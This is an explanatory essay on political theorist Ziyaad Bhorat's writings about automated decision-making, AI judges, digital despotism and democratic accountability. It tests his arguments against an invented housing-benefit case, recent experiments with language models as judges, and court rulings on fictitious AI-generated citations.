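# Ziyaad Bhorat on algorithmic governance, legitimacy and democratic accountability

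## Who is Ziyaad Bhorat, and what has he written about decisions made by machines?

Ziyaad Bhorat is a South African political theorist who writes about automation and democracy. In five essays and papers between 2017 and 2023, he asked what people lose when machines take over decisions that judges, officials and ordinary citizens used to make. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely settle, decisions about people. Algorithmic governance is the use of automated decision-making by courts, agencies and other bodies with public power. For example, a court may consult a risk score at a bail hearing, or a welfare office may use a model to flag claims for suspected fraud. Bhorat's main interest is what happens to people's ability to govern themselves, though he also cares about accuracy and bias, the focus of much writing on algorithmic governance.

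Bhorat came to political theory from business. According to his Harvard Kennedy School biography, he has a degree in economics with law from Cape Town, an MBA and a master's in African Studies from Oxford, where he was a Rhodes Scholar, and a doctorate in political science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), completed in 2022. Along the way he consulted for media companies, including Disney. In 2022–2023 he held two fellowships, one run by the University of Southern California with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and the other at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. His Berggruen project was on the classical roots of "a new despotism" at a time of rising digital authoritarianism, according to the institute's *Ziyaad Bhorat*, a profile from the start of the fellowship. He is now vice president of imagination and strategic growth at the Mozilla Foundation,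 a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet. He leads its fellowships and an arts and technology programme named Creative Futures, according to the foundation's *Ziyaad Bhorat*.

His writings on machine decisions, in order of publication, are these:

1. openDemocracy's *Do we still need human judges in the age of Artificial Intelligence?* is an opinion essay. A blog reposted it under the heading *10 August 2017* (2017), so it was out by then. Bhorat asks whether AI could do a judge's work, and how much of that work it should get.
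2. Brookings' *How to democratize automation* is a think-tank commentary. It carries no date, but the author's note has him as a doctoral candidate about to start at Harvard, which points to 2022. His question is how a democracy can stop automation from gathering power and skill in a few hands.
3. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, an undated essay for the magazine Noema, asks whether people can free themselves from automation at all. He mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and he had finished the essay before the next paper on this list.
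4. Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, reworks the Noema essay into a Carr Center discussion paper, dated 2 October 2023. Here he asks on what basis anyone could claim such a right, by which he means a qualified entitlement to alternatives and leverage that protect certain human abilities.
5. Bhorat (2023), in *Digital Despotism and Aristotle on the Despotic Master–Slave Relation*, is a research article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, online since 13 December 2023. It concerns "digital despotism", his name for a set of linked losses that leave people open to authoritarian rule.

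These works do not carry equal weight. Only the despotism article was peer-reviewed by a journal, and it deals far more with platform users and warehouse workers than with people who face a public office. Harvard published the discussion paper to invite comments, without formal review. The essay on judges deals most directly with a public body, but it is also the oldest and least academic, and its author's note introduces Bhorat as a "media and entertainment junkie". The order of publication is also a little misleading, because the journal received the despotism manuscript in February 2023. Bhorat was therefore working on despotism and on the right to freedom from automation at about the same time, and it would be a mistake to read the article as his last word on the discussion paper.

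Since 2023 his public work has moved to other subjects, mainly AI and the arts. The Mozilla Foundation's *Hollywood Creatives Call for AI Redesign* (2025) announced a report, co-written by 91 people from film, music, technology and academia, with eight rules for AI tools, such as keeping some friction in creative work and crediting sources. Bhorat spoke for the project. In September 2026 he explained a New York poster campaign that set little-known technologists against Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk (The News International, *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign*, 2026). The part of the later programme closest to his earlier subject is the Mozilla Foundation's *Creative Futures x Rhizome*, a call for artists to join a 2026 residency. It mentions in passing that algorithmic systems "increasingly mediate human decision-making", but does not name him. The only sources for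 his views on courts and public offices are the texts from 2017 to 2023.

### Why automation, and not AI

Most of what Bhorat thinks about machine decisions depends on how he defines automation. In the discussion paper, he defines it as "the general substitution or augmentation of human work with artificial tools" that can complete tasks by themselves. Including augmentation makes his definition broader than that of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom he quotes for comparison and who speak only of machines that substitute for labour. The sociologist Aaron Benanav keeps the term for innovations that substitute for labour fully. In the openDemocracy essay, Bhorat discusses the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that New Jersey judges consult on the risk of granting bail. The judge still makes the decision, with the algorithm's help, so using it counts as automation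 under Bhorat's definition but not under Benanav's. That seems to me the right result for public decisions, or at least the useful one, since an office can nearly always claim that its software only advises.

The drawback of the word "automation" is that it is so broad. A factory lathe, a supermarket's self-checkout till and a model that decides whether a family keeps its home all count. Bhorat knows that the word is hard to define, and quotes Otto Pragan, a trade union's research director, who told a congressional hearing in 1955 that he would not try because the members had already heard as many definitions as witnesses. When Bhorat writes about courts and agencies, he uses the narrower term "automated decision-making".

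In 2017 Bhorat focused on the distinction between algorithms, which he described as self-contained instructions, and AI, which can behave in surprising ways as it learns. Five years later, he argued in the Brookings commentary that AI has its roots in automation and that policymakers need to understand what this means for politics. He supported the claim with a piece of industrial history from David Noble.

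Twentieth-century American industry had two ways to automate machine tools. With record-playback, a machinist did the job by hand while a tape recorded his movements, and the machine repeated them. With numerical control, engineers turned the blueprint into coded instructions on cards or magnetic tape, so the machinist was no longer needed to guide the machine. The US Air Force's supply command stockpiled numerical-control machines in 1955, and Soviet planners gave the technique priority in their plan for 1966–1970. Record-playback ran short of funds. Noble argues that this happened because powerful institutions preferred the method that kept control with them, not because of cost. Bhorat concludes that central command is "baked in" to the technical base on which later computing and AI developed, and is there before anyone asks whether a particular system is biased.

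The history is good evidence for a weaker claim, that whoever pays for a machine can choose a design that takes decisions away from the people who work with it. But Bhorat traces the history only from numerical control to computerised lathes and warehouse robots, and he never shows how the politics of a milling machine would carry over to a statistical model in a welfare office. Record-playback was also automation by his own definition, and it left the machinist in charge. So the political question is who controls the machine, and automation matters because it raises that question again with every task people hand over.

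Aristotle supports this reading more firmly. In the *Politics*, he remarked that slaves and subordinate craftsmen would be unnecessary if tools could do their work unaided. Bhorat infers that slaves, subordinate workers and self-acting tools all fill the same role, working under someone's command. A new machine could therefore free people from toil, but it also threatens the people it can replace. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, objected to machines that owners brought in to cut hours or wages, not to technology in general. Bhorat thinks today's unease about AI is part of this long history, and that a debate confined to AI will miss most of it.

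A legal argument also supports his choice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", whether or not the processing involves AI. A claimant who loses her income is equally poor whether the decision came from a fixed rule in a spreadsheet or from a neural network. Still, the 2017 distinction had a point, which the later texts tend to blur. A clerk can read a fixed rule aloud to the person it affects, and she can respond to it, but a learned model may have no rule to read.

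### A housing benefit stops

In an invented case, a woman pays her rent with housing benefit from the city. The housing office runs every claimant's file through a model that a contractor built from old fraud investigations. The model scores each file from 0 to 100, and at 80 or above the payment stops without anyone opening the file. Hers scores 87. She had registered a second address for six weeks while she nursed her mother, and second addresses are common in the old fraud cases. She gets a letter saying her benefit has been suspended "following a review" and that she has a month to appeal, but her rent is due in nine days.

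Bhorat takes real examples of such decisions from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* describes predictive algorithms in American welfare, homelessness and child-protection agencies. In the Noema essay, he writes that these decisions can determine whether a person gets lifesaving care or dies after losing benefits.

Legitimacy is the quality that gives a public body the right, not merely the power, to make binding decisions. Suppose the city's rules allow an officer to suspend a benefit on reasonable suspicion. No officer suspected the woman of anything when the housing office stopped her money, so the office's right to withhold it is doubtful, and would be just as doubtful if she had been cheating.

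A South African judge, Opperman J, reasoned similarly about a judgment under appeal that cited a fictitious case. *The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, quotes his separate opinion. He thought AI was the most likely source of the false citation, but he did not find that a machine had decided the case. If he had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", he would have held that the court had infringed the appellant's constitutional rights. His reasons were the oath that judges take and a party's right to be heard by a court, neither of which depends on whether the judgment was correct.

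If the city council debated the model in public, voted for it and wrote the threshold of 80 into the benefit rules, the office would have much stronger legal authority, but the woman would be no better off. Her letter would still mention neither the score nor the second address, so she would have nothing to argue against, and she might lose the flat before an appeal panel sat. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. A right of appeal does not give her this if the appeal comes too late or if she cannot use it because she wasn't told the reasons for the decision.

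Or suppose the appeal works. A clerk opens the file, sees the explanation and restores the payment the same afternoon. The woman still owes her landlord a late fee, and the model will flag the same two addresses again next month. The clerk has no authority over either problem. The office blames the contractor, and the contractor replies that the office chose the threshold. The decision was fully contestable, but nobody in this city was responsible for it, meaning that no person or body had to answer for it and correct its errors.

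Democratic accountability concerns the ability of citizens at large to learn how officials use public power, demand reasons and impose consequences. A city might compensate every wronged claimant promptly but privately, so that voters never learn that a third of the stopped payments belonged to honest people. Or the city might publish the error rate, an opposition party might campaign against the model, and a majority might vote to keep it because it saves money. Citizens would then have held their government to account, even though the woman might still be waiting for her rent.

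Bhorat does not divide the matter this way, and he offers no theory of what makes a public body legitimate. In the discussion paper he applies the word "legitimate" to entitlements that people claim against automation, and in the despotism article to their grievances. He comes closest to contestability, since he wants people to have channels for challenging automated decisions. He says very little about responsibility, and when he calls for accountability in the despotism article, he is referring to technology companies. Any account of when he would think the housing office entitled to act must therefore be reconstructed from what he says about other things, chiefly autonomy, judgment and despotic rule.

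Those concerns would lead him to consider the clerks in the woman's case as well as the woman herself. She has lost her say in a decision that governs her life, and the clerks who used to weigh files like hers no longer get to practice doing so. They are losing what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical judgment, the skill of deciding well in particular cases, which people learn only by doing it. The clerk who restored the payment still had enough of it to see how a second address and a sick mother were connected, but Bhorat worries that the clerks who come after her may not.

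## Would he let a machine decide a court case?

In his 2017 openDemocracy essay, Bhorat wrote that AI might assist or even replace people in lower courts, but that human judges should remain "the final arbiters at the apex of any legal system". Unlike his other positions, he reached this one by asking what a judge does. By 2023 he wanted people to keep the final say over automated decisions more generally.

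He begins by distinguishing New Jersey's bail algorithm, which follows fixed instructions, from a system that learns from data and from the people it deals with. He cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of how learning can go wrong. Tay became racist and antisemitic within 24 hours of talking to the public on Twitter. He concludes that bias is harder to remove from AI than from an algorithm, though not impossible, and that an AI judge would need to be tested for bias.

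His other worry is autonomy. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued against replacing people with machines in positions that call for respect and care, such as that of a judge. By Bhorat's account, Weizenbaum argued that this would threaten human dignity and alienate and devalue people.

Bhorat then gives the reply that human judges are already biased and that AI could help correct them. He cites the American judge Richard Posner, who wanted to limit AI to that kind of help for the time being. As an example of how large the bias can be, Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* mentions one American judge who granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another who granted it to 88%. But Buckland also cites an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that American judges use for bail and sentencing. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled people of colour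 high-risk twice as often as white people.

Even if the machines were fairer, the reply would address only the objection about bias. Weizenbaum's objection would also apply to a perfectly fair machine, and Bhorat moves on without answering it.

### What a judge is supposed to be doing

Bhorat thinks that whether AI could do a judge's work depends on what law is. The British legal theorist H. L. A. Hart described a legal system as combining two kinds of rules. Primary rules set out what people must or must not do, such as the rule against stealing. Secondary rules govern how officials recognise, change and apply the primary ones. Bhorat thinks a programmer could in principle write both kinds into a machine. The late US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia held that a legal text means what reasonable people would have understood by it when it was adopted, and language software might also be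 able to work that out. In either case, the machine might be more consistent than the judge it imitated.

The American theorist Ronald Dworkin held that judges must choose the morally best reading of the law. Bhorat would let AI search the whole body of law for such a judge, but not choose the reading. Moral questions in law, he writes, "necessarily lie, or ought to lie, in the domain of human judgment".

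That sentence contains two claims, and he argues for neither. The first is that moral choice *necessarily* belongs to people, which means machines cannot do it. An experiment could disprove that. The second is that moral choice *ought* to belong to people, which could be true whatever experiments show, but it needs the kind of reason Weizenbaum gave.

Hart also fits Bhorat's argument less well than Bhorat supposes. Hart thought that every general rule has clear cases and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but the rule alone doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, so someone has to decide. Hart's judge therefore also faces the choice that Bhorat reserves for Dworkin's judge.

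A recent practice resembles the method he attributes to Scalia. A US appeals judge asked a language model whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and found the answer helpful, though it did not decide the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article, calls this practice "generative interpretation" and argues that models are not yet fit for it. One difficulty is that a small change in the question's wording can reverse the answer, which is a problem for a method whose appeal was consistency.

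### From 79 per cent to "Judge AI"

Bhorat's main evidence that a machine could decide cases is a program from University College London. It analysed 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, on torture and degrading treatment, fair trials and privacy. It reached the same verdict as the court in 79% of them and a different one in the remaining 120 or so. The facts of a case predicted the result better than the legal arguments did. Bhorat thought this would interest legal realists, who study what judges do rather than what they say they do.

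But the program worked from the court's own published judgments. Judges write up the facts when they already know, or nearly know, how the case will end, and a court that is about to find a violation has reason to describe the prison cell in detail. The program may have been detecting signs of a decision already made, which is much easier than deciding a new case from the two sides' papers. This possibility also weakens the finding about facts and legal arguments.

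Later experiments avoid this problem by giving people and language models the same undecided case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. (Eric Posner is a law professor at Chicago, not the judge whom Bhorat cites.) The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges, who followed precedent less closely. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment.

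The researchers then tried to make the model judge more like a person by telling it to consider sympathy and asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and the two researchers edited.

A later experiment compared how human judges and AI models decide which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules without error. So Bhorat was right that a machine could imitate a judge who applies rules, and could do it more consistently. Posner doubts that this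 counts in the machines' favor, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

The human judges did not obviously do better, though. If a defendant's likeable character had no bearing on the legal question, a judge swayed by it was showing the kind of bias that Bhorat hoped AI would correct. Posner and Saran lean the other way in their summary, reasoning that experienced judges may know when a strict rule gives an unjust result. The experiment cannot settle whether sympathy should have a role, because it measured only whether sympathy swayed the judges.

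Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to Dworkin's problem. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy made them a little less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people.

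This gives Bhorat's "necessarily" some support, but only for models released by 2025. It also suggests that if a court used such a model, whoever wrote the instruction would still be making the moral choice, once for all cases.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gives mixed support to the hope that AI would at least be less biased than people. Prestige influenced the models less than it influences people, but the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. Results also differed between models and from one run to the next.

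*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the entrance exam for the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. They did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the judgment-writing part. Models have improved so much since then that this failure is weak evidence about what a court could use now.

Posner has a reason for keeping human judges that does not depend on how well the models perform. In a close case, he wants a person to decide "so we can argue about it". That would support Bhorat's "ought" on grounds of accountability, because citizens can criticise a judge for a decision.

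### Who gets the human judge?

If human judges are kept to make moral choices, it is odd to reserve them for the top of the court system, because lower courts make such choices too. Bail, Bhorat's own first example, is a decision about a person's liberty, and lower courts make it every day. Trial judges also decide whom to believe. Buckland, a British politician who has sat part-time as a criminal judge, illustrates this with King Solomon, who identified the true mother by watching how two women reacted to his threat to cut the child in half.

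In *No judicial drones*, Smith reports on interviews with twelve British judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One judge could imagine using a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not for sending someone to prison or taking children into care. Cases of both those kinds usually start in a lower court and often end there.

Bhorat's reasoning would therefore fit a division by type of case better than one by level of court. Buckland suggests that a well-trained clerk or an algorithm might handle thousands of formulaic matters, like the guilty pleas and simple traffic offences that courts in England and Wales have already moved online. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat proposes trying AI in minor cases if all parties consent, and says he would have let a "judge-bot" rule on his own traffic ticket.

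Private arbitration has gone some way in this direction. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the South African lawyer Milo (2026) describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association has offered since November 2025 for small construction disputes that need no witnesses. The model summarises each side's case, the parties check the summary, and the model drafts an award for a trained human arbitrator to review and finalise.

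Consent partly answers Weizenbaum's objection, because nobody is forced to accept the machine. But while two building firms can agree on an arbitrator, a person facing eviction or a criminal charge seldom chooses who hears the case. A small sum can also matter a great deal, as in the housing example, where one month's rent determined whether the woman kept her home.

Bhorat's arrangement also relies on appeals. A person who loses before a machine in a lower court can reach a human judge only by appealing, which takes money, time and some idea of what went wrong. Appeal courts often accept the first court's findings of fact, so a litigant whose evidence the machine rejected might never have a person hear it.

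### A South African court on machine judges

A recent case shows how much work an appeal can require. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a South African High Court case, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge refused and ordered that they stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that second order before three judges. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers submitted a list of errors in the acting judge's reasons. Several citations were wrong, some quotations came partly from other cases, and five paragraphs cited a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*.

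All three judges dismissed the appeal on 31 July 2026, and two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, made the remarks on machine decisions mentioned in the housing example. The right she had in mind is in section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or, where appropriate, another independent tribunal. She wrote that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent" and stressed that other people must be able to find and check the law a judge relies on.

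Her view largely rules out the division Bhorat proposed in 2017. The suspect ruling came from a single acting judge, and three human judges then heard the appeal. Even so, she would have held that the father's rights had been infringed if a machine had made the first decision. On this reasoning, a human judge on appeal does not make up for a machine in the court below. But her remarks do not bind other courts, because the outcome did not depend on them.

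The father had advantages that most litigants lack. The court described him as wealthy, with luxury homes and expensive cars, and he had senior counsel. A librarian at the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed the errors his team had found. Even so, Opperman reached the same result after reconsidering the order under the correct law, and the court made the father pay the other side's costs. A tenant without a lawyer would first have had to discover that *Lubbe* was invented.

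Opperman notes that India's Supreme Court took a stricter line the same month. It held that a decision based on invented precedents is no decision at all, and that courts must set it aside even if the false material made no difference to the result. Litigants would not have to prove that the error mattered, but they would still have to find it. Suing the judge may not help, because an American court has ruled that judicial immunity covers a judge who allegedly relied wholly on AI, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026).

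Bhorat's warning that reliance on AI would blur the line between human and machine judging has held up better than his division between courts. Opperman lists drafting support among the uses that courts generally accept if the judge checks the output. Lee (2026) reports in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, have adopted guidelines that forbid judges to use AI to draft their reasons but allow them to use it to revise or translate text they have already written. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine a practice between human and machine judging, in which a model contributes to the opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility.

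The problem is older than AI. In 1999 Milo, then a trainee, wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to his clerk. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint, saying the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. By that test, a judge may use a model's draft only if she thinks the case through herself.

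Outsiders can hardly tell which she has done. South African judges do not have to reveal their drafts, so Webber Wentzel considers a right to a human judge difficult, if not impossible, to enforce. The firm cites media reports of a draft policy from the Chief Justice's office that would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and name the tool.

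## What harm does he think automated decisions do to democracy, and do other critics agree?

A court that relies on a model can wrong the people who appear before it. In his later texts, Bhorat argues that automated decisions can also damage democracy itself. He bases this claim on how engineers designed automated machines, the unequal harm that automated decisions do, and what people lose when they stop practising judgment.

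### Machines built for command

Bhorat's argument from design rests on Noble's history of machine tools. In that history, industry rejected record-playback, which left the machinist in charge, in favor of numerical control. Bhorat thinks the technology that followed has central command built into it, so he concludes in the Brookings commentary that automation is a growing challenge for democracy.

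He extends his argument from workers to citizens by pointing to a gap in skill. A small, well-paid group of specialists can build and direct software, while just over 30% of Americans have limited digital skills or none. He fears that governments will use technology to keep ordinary people far from power. His example is China, whose social credit systems can bar people from services for conduct the state considers untrustworthy.

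The argument fits a factory better than a public office. A housing clerk, unlike a machinist, answers to a council that voters elected. Those voters have good reason to want every clerk to apply the council's rules in the same way, so central command over clerks can serve democracy.

The housing model also resembles record-playback more than numerical control, because the contractor built it from old fraud investigations, which record how earlier officials worked. But a machinist using record-playback could make and reuse his own tape, whereas the contractor holds the housing model, and neither the clerks nor the voters can change it. The contractor's control is a better reason to worry about the housing office than any tendency of the technology itself toward central command.

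### Who pays for the errors

Bhorat's second argument draws on Virginia Eubanks's book about three American systems: one that automated welfare applications in Indiana, one that ranks homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and one that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In the discussion paper, Bhorat says that automated decisions do the most harm in historically marginalised communities and among people who use technology less. A family with savings can get by while a wrongly stopped payment is restored, but the woman in the housing example has no such protection when a system fails.

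That is an argument about fairness, and human officials have treated poor people unfairly too. The link to democracy comes from Eubanks's claim, which Bhorat quotes but doesn't develop, that automated decision-making recasts shared social decisions "as systems engineering problems". For example, choosing 80 over 90 as the housing model's threshold determines how many honest tenants will lose their rent money for each cheat the office catches. Voters could reasonably disagree about that choice, but they are unlikely to if it appears only as a setting in a contractor's software. Most don't claim housing benefit, so they may never find out that anyone made the choice.

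### Digital despotism

Bhorat develops the third argument, about lost practice, most fully in the despotism article. He takes Aristotle's "slave by nature" as an extreme case of lost freedom and identifies five features of that condition that digital technology might reproduce in a milder form. People lose ownership of their tools, come to depend on whoever runs the platforms, lose the ability to deliberate, and tend towards either rage or passivity. Those with few skills end up being used by others. He calls this a syndrome because each loss makes the others more likely. He does not equate it with slavery, and he warns that classical Athens and today's platforms are very different.

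For Aristotle, deliberation means working out how to reach an end. A person who cannot deliberate may know what she wants but not what she should do about it. Aristotle thought such a person was also unfit for politics. His word for the ability to deliberate, *bouleutikon*, is related to the name of the *boulē*, the council that ran Athens's daily affairs.

Bhorat thinks digital systems weaken deliberation through "choice architecture", the way a designer arranges people's options. He objects to designs that make the choice for people, but not to nudges that leave every option open. Some designs do this openly, such as the Amazon algorithms that specify in minute detail how warehouse workers do their jobs. The system holds the knowledge of the whole process, so the workers have little to decide. Other designs are less obvious. Bhorat cites the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa's example of a job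 applicant who has to use an automated hiring platform, where the form determines what she can say about herself. A benefits form could do the same if it had a box for a second address but no space to explain why the applicant has one.

Bhorat argues that letting an algorithm choose a film on Netflix may not be harmless, because people use the same capacity when they vote. His argument depends on treating judgment as one general ability, so that neglecting it in one place weakens it everywhere. He cites philosophers for this but no measurements. The discussion paper has firmer evidence that skills fade, from airline pilots who have trouble with mental tasks that the cockpit equipment normally does for them. But those pilots lost the skill they had stopped using, and nobody showed that this made them worse at unrelated tasks such as voting.

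Bhorat extends his argument from the individual to the people as a whole. Aristotle thought that a people who had become too slavish could not judge well together and would put up with a despot because they lacked the resentment to overthrow him. Bhorat thinks democracies are at risk for this reason. He starts with the condition of the people, which any government or political actor could exploit, including an elected one, whereas writers on "digital authoritarianism" usually start with an authoritarian regime and describe how it uses technology to watch and manipulate people. Following the political theorist Uğur Aytac, he adds that platforms outside public control can deprive citizens of their influence over politics even in a democracy.

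Bhorat's argument is reasonable as a warning about vulnerability, but he does not show that any democracy has declined because its citizens lost the ability to deliberate.

### The 2016 election

Bhorat supports his claim that automation affects how people vote with a study of the 2016 US presidential election, which he cites in three texts. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether Donald Trump gained more votes in places more exposed to industrial robots.

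They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets. To score each one, they took every industry's national increase in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015 and weighted it by that industry's share of local jobs. A town that depended on industries that were adding many robots got a high score. They then compared the scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

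Before adjusting for other factors, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the Republican share. The figure fell to about 0.5 points when the researchers compared only counties in the same state and adjusted for education, race, manufacturing jobs, Chinese imports and other factors. To get closer to cause and effect, they repeated the calculation using each area's mix of jobs in 1980, which recent local troubles could not have influenced, and found a rise of about 1.3 points. A similar estimate based on robot use in Europe was not statistically significant once they adjusted for all the other factors.

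Using the 1.3-point estimate, Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure to robots had grown 95% less. But in that scenario, her victory depends on winning Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the true effect were a few per cent smaller, Trump would still have become president. The researchers advise caution about this calculation.

Bhorat also overstates what the study shows. In the Brookings commentary he writes that anxiety about automation influenced the vote, but the researchers measured robots rather than anxiety. The word "anxiety" was in the title of an earlier version, *Political Machinery: Automation Anxiety and the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Automation in the workplace influenced the election of Donald Trump* (2017). The "rage against machines" that Bhorat mentions elsewhere comes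 from that version's abstract, where Frey and colleagues used it to describe low-skilled men in routine jobs. In the published version they note that Trump barely mentioned technology, and that few voters would have taken his pledge to bring back jobs as a promise to restrict automation.

The robot data leave out algorithms and other software, so the study doesn't cover welfare models or risk scores. It is also weak evidence of lost judgment. Workers who vote against the party in power after losing their jobs are holding a government to account, and vote totals cannot show whether they judged well. These workers also had the resentment that Aristotle's slavish people lack. Bhorat could answer that too much anger is also part of the syndrome, but if anger and passivity both count as symptoms, it is hard to think of an election result that would count against him.

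### Whose judgment does the housing model replace?

The argument from lost practice has another difficulty when applied to a public office. In the housing example, a clerk decided the woman's claim, so the clerk, not the woman, loses practice when the office automates the decision. Bhorat writes in the Noema essay that automated decision-making pushes deliberation "further away from ordinary people", but the woman was already some way from it. He would need a further premise to show that citizens lose judgment too, and he does not give one. The premises that follow are this report's assessment of what might fill the gap, not his own reasoning.

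Clerks are citizens and may bring what they learn at work to politics, but very few people in a modern city ever work in the housing office. This argument would have been stronger in Athens, where a large share of the citizens took turns in public office.

A more promising premise is that people exercise judgment when they deal with someone who is doing the same. Bhorat quotes the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who think AI is gradually replacing the need to "navigate, weigh and assess stories". To persuade a clerk, the woman would have had to work out which facts about her six weeks away mattered, and answer the clerk's doubts. She did not have to explain anything to the model. If citizens learn to give and weigh reasons in public offices, a city removes a chance to practise each time it automates a decision like hers. This is plausible, but it assumes that clerks used to listen.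 Where the old system sent out form letters, little is lost by using the model. A prompt appeal before a person would also give her the same practice.

*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* suggests a different link between automation and harm to democracy. On this view, a public decision should be part of a "community of practice" through which public interests can take shape, and models are too opaque for their results to fit into one. The public would then lose something even if no citizen became worse at judging. This differs from Bhorat's argument about skill, and automation would not be the only cause, since privatisation arguably has the same effect.

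Bhorat's own article contains a counterexample to the idea that people lose their judgment when they delegate work. Public slaves did much of the administrative work of Athens. Aristotle described slaves as tools and thought that leaving work to them gave citizens time to deliberate. He approved of masters who freed themselves for politics and philosophy by having a steward manage their slaves. The arrangement was unjust to the slaves, but the citizens kept their judgment because they still argued and voted in the assembly and sat on juries. Bhorat's evidence therefore supports the claim that clerks lose judgment, but whether other citizens do depends on where else they can practise it.

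### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher (2016) makes a more direct argument about legitimacy in *The threat of algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund warned that anyone who judges a government only by its results may have to accept epistocracy. Danaher thinks the same reasoning could lead people to accept rule by algorithm.

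Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in public decisions and to understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. The woman would need to be able to examine and question the factors the model uses, though not every detail of how it works. Telling her only that it looks for likely fraud would not be enough. Danaher expects this kind of scrutiny to be difficult because companies and governments keep algorithms secret, because systems that learn from data often cannot provide explanations for their results, and because each new algorithm interacts with many others.

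Danaher and Bhorat both use Amazon's warehouses as an example, but different things trouble them. Danaher describes software that stores goods wherever there is shelf space, so workers can't find anything without its directions. He is troubled that no human can follow the system, while Bhorat is troubled that the company uses it to command the workers. If the housing office replaced its model with a short, published list of points, Danaher would have much less to object to, but Bhorat's objection would remain because the clerks would still have nothing to decide.

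Bhorat and Danaher agree that people should take part in decisions, and both fear "moral patiency", a state in which people receive decisions instead of making them. Danaher thinks that even personal AI assistants could lead to it. In the despotism article, Bhorat cites a later book of Danaher's, not the algocracy paper, and criticizes it for discounting how digital systems affect people's practical reasoning.

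Danaher is more explicit about what a public body might gain in return, such as help for an understaffed tax agency in finding evaders. He also considers the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting officials' discretion can protect minorities from their bias, which would count against Bhorat's argument about unequal harm. Danaher does not endorse it, because software can copy the biases of the people who make it, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them. Bhorat accepts that automation can sometimes make decisions fairer and more efficient, but he never says how much loss of judgment would outweigh those gains.

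In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when its consequences violate the public's rights and the duties owed to the public. A minister who conceals her reasons, for example, may break a duty to explain herself. But an algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new grounds for their criticism.

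His reply is strongest against a system in which software itself governs. In the housing example, a public body with its own duties uses the software. The Dutch state, similarly, had to respect people's right to private life whatever software it used. According to *The contractual vacuum*, the District Court of The Hague held that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated that right because its workings were not transparent or foreseeable enough. The ruling fits Volkov's account of why opacity matters, and it does not undermine Danaher's conclusion where a public body remains in charge.

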